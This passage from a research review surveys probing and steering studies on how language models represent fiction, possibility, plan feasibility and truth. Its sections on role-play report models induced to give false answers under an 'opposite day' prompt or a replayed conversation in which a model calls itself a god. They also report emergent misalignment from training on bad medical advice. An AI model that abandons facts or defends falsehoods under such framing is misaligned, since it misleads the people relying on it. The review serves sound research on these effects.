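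Qwen3-8B almost perfectly separated pairs such as Sherlock Holmes and Arthur Conan Doyle in the completion test, even though Holmes is at least as well known as Doyle, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The simplest additional explanation is that the model recalls that Holmes is a character in detective stories, a fact stored in much the same way as the fact that Paris is in France. A model could store thousands of such facts without any general representation of what makes a text fictional, and none of them would help with a plan it had just written.

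Familiarity also doesn't explain the layout that Dies and colleagues found. If the activations mainly reflected familiarity, famous fiction should have been near the true statements and the inventions far away, but the opposite happened. The inventions may have been near the true statements because the program that generated their names gave them letter patterns close to those of real names.

Detection had little effect on what Gemma 2-2B wrote. It made up answers to about 70% of the questions about fake things. When Galeone and colleagues removed the detecting direction from its activations, its next word for "Norlandia" barely changed. Adding a different detecting direction made it invent answers more often. Llama-3.2-1B, in contrast, declined to answer every time. So a model can register that something is unfamiliar and still answer, and whether it does varies by model.

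### Format and wording

A probe could also succeed entirely because of format, as one did in a study unrelated to fiction. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, took 750 problems from three published tests, one each for deduction, induction and choosing the best explanation. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When the researchers removed whatever they could predict from the source of the problem, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing would give.

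They conclude that format explains all of the separation. The drop to chance is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because each type of reasoning came from its own test, so removing the source also removes any real difference in reasoning, as they partly acknowledge. Their steering experiment also supports their conclusion, since 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the one meant to change the type of reasoning, but it covered no more than 15 problems. The study does establish that we can learn nothing about reasoning from a perfect probe when every type comes from a different source.

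The fiction studies are less exposed to this problem, to varying degrees. Dies and colleagues used the same sentence templates for every kind of statement and included negated versions. They also compared the distribution of letter pairs in the names. Fictional names differed most from real ones in the set about words, yet that was also where famous fiction was closest to the facts in activation space. Letter patterns are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the separation between fiction and fact. The comparison was crude, however, because it measured how unevenly letter pairs were distributed, not which pairs occurred.

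A more serious weakness is that Dies and colleagues wrote the fictional statements themselves but took the true, false and invented ones from an earlier data set. The fictional statements may therefore have stood apart because of their different origin. All the statements used the same templates, but their content was not always comparable. For example, real cities are in countries, whereas Bikini Bottom is in an ocean and Quahog, from the cartoon *Family Guy*, is in Rhode Island.

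The completion test has the tightest control, because nothing in the prompt changes except the name.

| Study | What it held constant | What could still explain the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Dies and colleagues | Subject and sentence template | Origin of the statements, sorts of places and words named |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Everything but the name, with pairs matched by type | Familiarity, facts recalled about the name |
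| Nutter and colleagues | Everything but the name, with types balanced | The same, plus the selection of wordings and names |
| Galeone and colleagues | Subject of the question | Familiarity, the look of the names |

Features found by sparse autoencoders can also track wording rather than whether a text is fictional. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one from the old model GPT-2 Small that an automatic labeller linked to the distinction between reality and fiction. The feature makes words such as "folklore", "fiction" and "reality" more likely to come next. It may respond when people discuss whether something is true but stay inactive during an actual story. Researchers have found fiction features in a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering is the way to find out what those features do.

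All four studies in the table change what a sentence or question is about, whereas a frame changes the text around it. To test whether a model registers the frame, one would write the same police procedure as a short story and as a report, do the same with the "enhance" step, and check whether a probe trained to distinguish story from report on one procedure also works on the other. Experiments that run truth probes inside stories come closer to this test, but they measure truth rather than fictionality.

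## How models represent what is possible and impossible

A model could keep a fictional step out of a plan without recognising it as fiction, provided it represents that the step wouldn't work. Researchers have mostly studied a much simpler version of this ability, telling single events that could happen from those that could not. This is different from telling true statements from false ones, since a false statement can describe a possible event.

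### Four categories of event

Philosophers and psychologists sort events into modal categories by whether they could happen. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sentence openings, such as "chilling a drink using", each with one ending per category. They asked 149 people to sort the events and 50 people to rate how likely the events were.

| Category | Meaning | "Chilling a drink using ..." | Answers that matched the label | Mean likelihood rating (0 to 100) |
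|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Possible but unusual | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Makes no literal sense in any world | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

For plans, the important boundary is between the improbable and the impossible. People rarely chill a drink with snow, but it works, and a good plan for an unusual goal may need several such steps. People sometimes misjudged this boundary, calling 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable.

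Inconceivable events, such as using yesterday to cool a drink, fail because of what the words mean, since yesterday isn't something a person can use. They matter less because hardly anyone would put one in a plan. The category is still useful for reading the research, because several studies use "impossible" for inconceivable events, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

### What sentence probability shows

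The simplest test compares the probabilities that a model gives to two sentences. Researchers often report surprisal, which is high when the model gives an ending low probability:

$$S(c \mid p) = -\log P(c \mid p)$$

Here $p$ is the opening of the sentence and $c$ is the ending.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models trained only to predict text. They swapped the two nouns in sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" and checked whether each model gave the sensible version a higher probability. When the swapped version was impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models were right 93% to 98% of the time. When it was unlikely but possible, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they were right 74% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

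One possible reason is that people write about unusual events more often than ordinary ones, which makes unusual events look more common than they are. Kauf and colleagues also found that a sentence's probability depended heavily on its words. The scores of sensible sentences correlated with those of their absurd counterparts (correlations of 0.57 to 0.95). An absurd sentence made of common words can therefore get a higher probability than a sensible one made of rare words. Raw probability is a poor measure of whether an event could happen, even in a model that gets most matched pairs right.

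*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can distinguish possible events from impossible ones. It compared a sentence in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket with one in which a brake does. Only the explorer could conceivably do this, but brakes have more to do with cars. On pairs like this, none of the models tested did better than chance in English or Mandarin. In a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the topic.

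This looks a lot like the problem with the blurred license plate. "Enhance" goes naturally with "blurred image", so a model that relies on related words would favour the step whether or not it worked. The comparison is not exact, because every impossible sentence Michaelov and colleagues used had an object doing something only a living thing can do. They also tested only models without later training as assistants.

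Hu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with their 70 openings. In all five of their neural models, which had between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Simple word counts can't explain this, because a program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the four categories. The two studies are compatible, because Hu and colleagues did not set out to pair unrelated possible endings with related impossible ones, and averages can differ clearly even when a model gets many individual pairs wrong.

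Surprisal measures how well an ending fits the text before it, so in a story it's closer to narrative plausibility than to feasibility. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his fire-breathing dragon, where "dragon" is a very likely word although no dragons exist. Similarly, in a thriller, the legible license plate should have low surprisal even if the model represents that the trick can't work.

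### A direction for each distinction

Activations might contain a cleaner signal than the final probabilities do. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for one by finding a direction for each pair of categories, which they call a modal difference vector. To separate improbable from impossible events, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 70 matched pairs from *Shades of Zero*. In one pair, someone bakes a cake inside an air fryer or inside a freezer.
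2. They ran each sentence through the model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. They subtracted the impossible sentence's activations from the improbable one's within each pair and averaged the differences, which amounts to the recipe for finding a direction described earlier.

Both sentences in a pair have the same opening, so the subtraction should remove much of what the model encodes about cakes and leave what it encodes about the category.

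To classify a new pair, they computed $h^\top v$ for each sentence, where $h$ is the model's activations on that sentence and $v$ is the vector, and labelled the sentence with the larger value as improbable. They chose the layer by testing each layer on pairs left out of the average.

They then tried the same vectors, without recalculating them, on three other sets of sentences. One set came from a psychology experiment and includes events that are impossible for other reasons, such as cleaning a cloud. The other two were adversarial, meaning that simple shortcuts should fail on them. One was the set from Kauf and colleagues, in which the teacher and the laptop swap places but the words stay the same. The other was the English set that Michaelov and colleagues had used, which contains misleadingly related words.

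In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction in these sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They also did better overall than random directions and the directions along which activations vary most. The vectors were reliably right on the pairs with misleading words, which sentence probability systematically got wrong. A model can therefore give "brake" the higher probability while its activations mark that sentence as the stranger one.

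This is a good answer to the doubt that Michaelov and colleagues raised, but only for inconceivable events. Both adversarial sets test such events, since a brake that hands out parking tickets and a laptop that buys a teacher both count as inconceivable in Lepori and colleagues' scheme. The evidence that the vector for improbable and impossible events works on new material comes only from the psychology experiment, which has no misleading pairs. An "enhance" step that fails for physical reasons but fits its topic perfectly would be a harder test than any of these.

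The test is also easier than judging a plan because the task is always to match two sentences to their categories. A plan usually comes without a matched alternative that differs in whether it would work.

### When the distinctions appear

In the six models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors were much less reliable, and they were worse than sentence probability at separating probable from inconceivable events. Four of the six belong to the GPT-2 family, from 2019, so older training methods and less training text could have contributed along with size.

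The distinctions appeared in roughly the same order as models got larger, as one model went through training, and from early to late layers within a model. Models first separated inconceivable events from the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable events from improbable ones, and finally improbable events from impossible ones. Hu and colleagues also found that surprisal separated this last pair late in the training of another model. Small models may therefore be weakest at telling improbable events from impossible ones, the distinction that plans most depend on. Today's leading models are far larger than any that Lepori and colleagues tested, so they have probably learned it for simple events like these.

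Newer models still have trouble with related borderline cases. *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) had models judge the plausibility of events such as someone catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. The person could be a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible). Six models were tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the best reached only 57% accuracy on somewhat implausible events. The eight people who rated the sentences also disagreed most near the boundary between plausible and implausible. The test measures how well a person fits a scene, not whether the event could happen, since a hockey player can catch a soccer ball. A low score therefore isn't evidence that a model would misjudge what is feasible.

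It is also unclear what the vector that separates improbable from impossible events represents. It could be a mixture of several kinds of oddness. When Lepori and colleagues compared their vectors with people's ratings of sentences, this one tracked how likely people thought an event was, but also how easy the sentence was to picture, how much sense it made and how grammatical it was. The vector that separates probable from improbable events mostly tracked likelihood.

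Lee (2026) reached a similarly cautious conclusion about logical impossibility in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. A probe on Gemma 3 4B, a small model, could tell coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and unresolved puzzles with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. But the model itself labeled 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, when only 32 were. Lee argues that the model may represent that something is wrong with a statement without representing what is wrong, and that the results don't establish a single concept of impossibility. A contradiction is also impossible for a different reason than baking a cake in a freezer, so a single direction in the model's activations might not represent both.

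### Agreement with people

People don't always agree on what is possible, and Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict their disagreements. They measured each event along three vectors and fitted a formula that turned the three numbers into the share of people who would choose each category. They tested the formula on events left out of the fit. It predicted people's answers better than similar formulas based on sentence probability or random directions. These examples, which they picked as illustrations, come from Gemma-2-9B:

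| Event | People who said "possible" | Estimate from the vectors | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

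The sentences about staying awake are almost identical, and the model assigns them nearly the same probability. The estimates from the vectors fall as the time gets longer, so the activations must carry some information about how long people can go without sleep. But these estimates come from a formula fitted to what people said, so they aren't the model's own estimates of the chance that someone could stay awake that long.

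In the middle case, nearly half of the people said that staying awake for five days was impossible, but people have stayed awake for longer. The estimate of 0.67 partly reflects the same doubt. A vector that matches human intuition is useful for studying how people think, but it may misrepresent feasibility wherever intuition is wrong. If enough people believe that software can sharpen any image, a model trained on their writing could represent the "enhance" step as improbable rather than impossible, or even as probable.

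### What steering with these vectors shows

A vector may separate categories without affecting what the model writes. In an appendix, Lepori and colleagues tested for such an effect by steering two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote 30 new sentence openings, such as "Someone fed the child with a". While the model completed each one, they multiplied a modal difference vector by five and added it to the activations at one layer, to steer the model away from probable events and towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones. For each opening, they took the five most likely next tokens and had the model generate four more after each.

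Steering sometimes had a striking effect. Without it, Gemma wrote that the child was fed with a spoon or a bottle of milk. When Gemma was steered towards the impossible, its endings included a song, a video game and a snake. Other results are much less clear. Gemma also wrote that someone measured the furniture with a laser when it was steered towards the impossible, although a laser works well for this. Llama wrote that someone hit the ball with a bat when it was steered towards the inconceivable.

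Lepori and colleagues measured the overall effect by calculating the surprisal of the new endings using the same model without steering. Average surprisal was lowest for endings written without steering and generally rose from improbable to impossible to inconceivable, the same order Hu and colleagues found for sentences written by people. Lepori and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes.

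Surprisal measures only how unlikely the original model was to write an ending, so this result is not evidence that the endings became less feasible. Snow has higher surprisal than ice as a way to chill a drink, but both work. Gibberish also has high surprisal, and one of Gemma's "inconceivable" endings was garbled web formatting. Almost any large disturbance to a model's activations could make its text less expected. The appendix reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so this explanation can't be ruled out. If the vector towards inconceivable events is the longest, multiplying every vector by five disturbs the model most in that condition, which could explain part of the order.

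In a better test, people would judge whether each ending could happen, without knowing how the researchers had steered the model. The researchers would also steer the model towards the possible, which they never did in this experiment, because making an unworkable step workable is much more useful than making a model write about snakes as cutlery.

### Possible steps and a plan that fails

Suppose investigators looking for the car plan to wait a month for a laboratory report before asking nearby shops for footage, but the shops' recorders overwrite everything after a week. The plan will fail because the footage will be gone by the time they ask. Each step is possible on its own, though, so a vector that sorts sentences by whether they describe possible events could mark every step as fine.

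Let $s_0$ be the situation at the start, $a_t$ the step taken at time $t$, and $s_t$ the situation afterwards. If each step has a definite result, then

$$\text{the plan is feasible} \iff a_t \text{ is possible in } s_{t-1} \text{ for every } t, \text{ and } s_n \text{ meets the goal}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps. The modal categories cover only whether $a_t$ is possible in ordinary circumstances. They leave out what earlier steps have changed and whether the last situation is the one the planner wanted. In real life the results of steps are also uncertain, and small risks add up. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, the whole plan has only a 36% chance.

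Models seem to do worse with implausible sequences of events than with single implausible events. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026), a study of Basque and Italian, compared stories made implausible by the order of events with stories that contained an implausible event. Every model did worse on the stories with an implausible order, in every language and on every measure.

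In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) came closer to probing feasibility in a whole plan. They trained Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of puzzle. In one, Blocksworld, the model has to build a certain stack by moving one block at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. Whether a move is possible can therefore depend on the moves before it.

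The researchers stopped each plan at a random point and added every conceivable next move, possible or not. They then trained a probe to distinguish possible moves from impossible ones using the model's activations. By the middle layers, the probe was almost perfect, with an F1 score near 1.0. F1 combines the share of possible moves the probe found with how often it was right when it classified a move as possible. It suits this test because often more than 90% of the moves were impossible. The model had seen only possible moves in training, so it had not learned the difference from labelled mistakes.

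The model's output did not always reflect this information. When trained on efficient solutions, the model ranked every possible next move above every impossible one in only about 9% of test plans, compared with about 81% when trained on random sequences of possible moves. The low figure is partly a result of learning to solve puzzles efficiently, since that training does little to reward giving probability to possible but pointless moves. Still, it shows that how a model ranks steps can be a poor guide to what its activations contain.

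The gap between steps and plans appeared when Emami and colleagues asked models trained on three to five blocks to stack six to ten. The table gives averages over three training runs, and some results varied a lot between runs.

| Blocks | Random training: every move possible | Random training: goal reached | Efficient training: every move possible | Efficient training: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
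| 6 | 72% | 0% | 64% | 59% |
| 7 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 | 55% | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| 9 | 51% | 0% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 10% | 6% |

After training on random moves, the model wrote plans with no impossible moves more than half of the time, but none of its plans reached the goal. This is probably because random sequences often double back, so a model learns the rules from them but not how to reach distant goals. Probes could still read from the model's activations whether the next move was possible, but even an accurate probe of this kind would not have detected that the plans failed to reach the goal.

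Blocksworld is much simpler than finding a car. It has a short, complete list of rules, and the model had seen thousands of examples. Emami and colleagues did not alter the activations to test whether the model used this information when it chose its moves.

### Predicting success before the answer

Another way to study whole solutions is to predict success directly instead of checking each step. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would get a mathematics or coding problem right, using the model's activations after it had read the problem but before it had written anything. They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

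For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe scored 0.84 on mathematics. A classifier that saw only the words of the problem scored 0.64, and one that saw only its length scored 0.61, so the activations contained information about success that these simple features missed. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, which made it reason for longer, increased its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's score from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the activations still contained some information that the simple probe couldn't extract. Success is probably harder to predict when much of the work is still to come, as is likely with plans for difficult goals.

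Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that activations predicted how hard people find a problem more accurately than how often the model solves it. On a set of competition problems, predictions of human difficulty correlated with the real values at 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for predictions of the model's success rate. As with staying awake for five days, what people think of a task may be easier to read from a model than the facts that decide the outcome.

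Some of this information may also be visible in what a model writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Surface features of the text predicted success barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.515, and adding the activations raised this by 0.243. But the activations did not outperform every method that used only the text, and a language model fine-tuned for the task predicted success better than the surface features did. An attentive reader might therefore spot a failing plan about as well as a probe could.

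Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is also different from judging whether a plan would work. If a model correctly says that nobody can read a license plate from a hopelessly blurred frame, a probe that predicts correct answers should give the request a high score even though it can't be met. Mathematics problems have known answers and Blocksworld has fixed rules, so researchers can label thousands of examples automatically. To train a similar probe on plans for finding a car, they would first need to know the outcomes of a large number of such plans.

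## Whether stories and roles change what a model represents as true

Researchers who study how a story or a role affects a model's activations have mostly measured truth rather than feasibility, because true and false statements are easy to collect by the thousand, while plans with known outcomes are scarce. But if playing a role can make a model represent false statements as true, it might also make the model represent unworkable steps as workable.

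### Truth directions

A truth direction is a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score higher than false ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tests for such directions in the LLaMA-2 models, using short statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger models, a probe trained only on comparisons of two numbers distinguished correct Spanish translations from incorrect ones with over 95% accuracy.

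True sentences also tend to be likely, so the probe might only have separated likely text from unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that makes the sentence false. Truth and log-probability had a correlation of −0.63 for negated statements about cities, compared with 0.85 for ordinary ones. They also trained a probe on text without factual claims, in which the last token was either the most likely or the hundredth most likely according to a model. That probe did worse than chance on some sets of statements, especially those where the likelier ending was false. A direction that works on both ordinary and negated statements must therefore represent something besides likelihood.

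Their steering results are harder to interpret. Adding a truth direction made LLaMA-2-13B label false translations as true, with up to 85% of the effect of replacing them with true ones. But a direction taken from the likely and unlikely text achieved 70%, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Part of the reason may be that truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated in the translations they tested.

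Because all their statements were uncontroversial, they could not separate "true" from "commonly believed".

### What fits the context

A truth direction may also track what fits the surrounding text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way such a direction can arise. If true statements mostly appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that tracks truth can predict upcoming text better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. For the same reason, it would help a model to track whatever the current document treats as true, even in a novel. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes agreement with world knowledge, which it calls "factuality", from contextual truthfulness, which can include fictional information.

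Context can change a probe's score for a statement, even when the context is irrelevant. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave models a premise, such as that four children are playing in water, followed by a conclusion, such as that the children are wet. Relevant premises usually moved the probe's score for the conclusion in the right direction. But when the probe was trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often moved the score about as far as the relevant premise did. Training on examples with premises reduced the effect of random characters to roughly half that of a relevant premise. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and newer ones may be less affected by irrelevant text.

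Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with several types of truth, including facts about the world and facts within fictional worlds, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. A high truth score is therefore poor evidence that something could happen. If a technician in a famous film reads a license plate from a blurred frame, the sentence reporting it may score as true. This does not mean that the model confuses Middle-earth with Earth, because most readers would also take the sentence about Frodo as a correct claim about a book.

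The same probes did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on statements that followed the instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the types together also worked on these statements, so the information was still present under the instruction, but a probe trained only on plain statements did not detect it.

Context also changes the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the difference between a model's activations for true and false answers with and without added context, which included film synopses and fact checks. Adding context always changed the direction of this difference at least slightly. In one set of questions, context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge changed it more than context that agreed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in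 LLMs*, found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and fail when the model must work out intermediate results, such as when counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Judging a plan is more like counting than recalling, because each step depends on what the earlier steps achieved.

### Conversations that reversed the facts

Lampinen and colleagues followed a truth direction through whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions and balanced them so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". Some were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences). They put each possible answer into the model's mouth and recorded its activations as it processed the word "Yes"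 or "No". A probe then scored how factual each answer looked, and they summarised the scores as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, $a_i^+$ is its correct answer and $a_i^-$ is the wrong one. The margin is positive when the probe scores correct answers as more factual overall and negative when it scores wrong ones as more factual.

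The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with absurd answers, including that all the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The first version of this probe then scored wrong answers to unrelated science questions as more factual than correct ones. It had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To correct for this, they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with the correct answers labelled as factual in both.

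They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written, as if they were its own. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Even with the improved probe, the margin became negative for questions on each conversation's topic, while it stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

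| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case because the "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the margin reversed similarly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin switched back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. These quick reversals suggest that the model was representing what its current role treats as true, without any lasting change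 in what it had learned.

### Two science-fiction stories

Explicit stories had much less effect than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues tested two cases in which a user asked for a story and the model appeared to write it. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it somewhat more.

There were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in more than their fictional frame. No pair presented the same claims once as a story and once as a role. The consciousness story comes closest, since a conversation on the same subject reversed the margin, but the events and wording were different. The timing of the questions may also matter, because a user's question about the real world is naturally outside the fiction after a story but can sound like the next line of the scene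 after a role-play. The stories might have had more effect if a character had asked the questions.

Larger models may be more susceptible to roles. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 shifted somewhat less than the 27-billion version, and the 4-billion version hardly shifted. This could be because small models make less use of long contexts in general. The researchers also tried Qwen3-14B, a model from another family, but could repeat only the opposite-day test. Qwen3-14B answered the consciousness questions at about chance even before any conversation.

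In another experiment, they steered Gemma just before it answered, along a direction that normally pushes it towards "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no" on questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. A direction that makes a model more realistic at the start of a conversation might therefore make it less realistic later. Testing the direction on one conversation would not rule this out for another.

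### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black reached a seemingly opposite result. They had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Renaissance adviser. For each character, they generated 120 false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and compared them with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

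They rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 was the average for true ones:

$$\text{truth score} = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

where $s$ is the raw score. On this scale, training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the character would have accepted scored 0.86. The training had clearly worked on the surface, since the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time.

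Two other kinds of training had larger effects. In character training, the researchers wrote a short description of a character's voice and worldview, trained the model towards answers that followed the description, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The other kind produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, behaves badly in many other areas. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

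| Training | Rise in truth score of false claims | Defended a false claim when challenged | Reasoned from a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in a character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

When challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," models trained only on a character's voice usually withdrew the false claim, often while staying in character. When a claim was true and the character accepted it, however, they defended it 65% of the time. After character training, the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

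The last row is not directly comparable with the other two. Its rise of 0.28 is for false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its other figures cover 13 kinds of claim. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the amount of training explained the difference, and found that the misaligned models still shifted more than characters trained on as many examples.

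Role-play did have some internal effect. Instructions to play a character lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for falsehoods the character would have believed. Scores were also modestly related to behaviour. The models defended about 7% of claims whose score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, so even the larger shifts in score might partly reflect changes in those.

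### Why the two studies differ

The results are consistent if a role mainly changes whether the model represents claims already established in the conversation as true. In the chakras conversation, the model had repeatedly asserted the ideas it was then asked about. Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin had an identity and a manner of speaking, but he usually had not defended the aether earlier in the conversation. The model may have treated the aether more like sound in a vacuum, a general fact whose representation the chakras conversation did not change.

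This explanation is incomplete because Darwin's scientific errors are at least as much a part of his role as chakras are of a spiritual guide's. A model that represents whatever its role treats as true should therefore have shifted more on those errors. Model size does not explain the difference either, since Llama 3.3 70B is larger than any of the Gemma models, though comparisons across model families are unreliable.

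The different probes could explain the different results. Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on answers to questions and included opposite-day prompts, while Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on plain statements. Sturgeon and colleagues normally placed each claim in the user's message, where a model need not endorse it, but scoring claims in the model's own message did not change their results much. Applying both probes to a model that has played Darwin defending the aether for ten turns would help settle the question.

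### Whether convincing detail makes an event seem likelier

A plan can also seem workable because it makes a good story. Adding detail often increases narrative plausibility, but it can never make the whole description more probable:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

For example, "the police find the car" is at least as likely as "the police find the car after a mechanic recognises its unusual exhaust", although the longer version may be easier to imagine. Judging the longer version more likely is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983.

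In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested for the conjunction fallacy in Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. They asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered the well-known version correctly in all 500 attempts and an adapted version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answers. It had probably learned the famous example without learning the rule that two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Across 30 such tasks, it made the error in 54% of 15,000 responses, and its accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the answers.

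General-purpose models did much better in *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026). On 50 conjunction items, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, broke the rule at most 10% of the time. The two studies used different items and different kinds of model, so Jev's high error rate is more a warning about fast decision models and tests that use famous examples than evidence about the assistants people ask for plans.

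Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models to estimate the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two should add up to 100%, but in 14 models the total was higher, by 4 to 17 percentage points on average. They call this optimism, but a model would produce the same total if it overrated whichever outcome the question described, which would be closer to narrative plausibility. The excess disappeared when the scenario stated the actual rate of success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 gave totals below 100%.

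Adding one sentence of favourable context, such as a founder's ten years of experience in an industry, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable context lowered them by 7 to 10. These shifts may be reasonable, because experience is relevant to whether a company succeeds. A fairer test of vividness would add an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the founder's office. Another test in the same study gives better evidence of error. When several pieces of evidence pointed the same way, the estimates should have moved steadily in that direction, but those of five models failed to do so in 27% to 47% of cases.

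The conjunction rule applies to predictions and needs care with plans, because an extra detail can make a plan more likely to succeed. "Check the recorder's clock" does this for a plan to find the car. Extra detail is a warning sign when the plan depends on it, as when the mechanic must happen to notice the exhaust.

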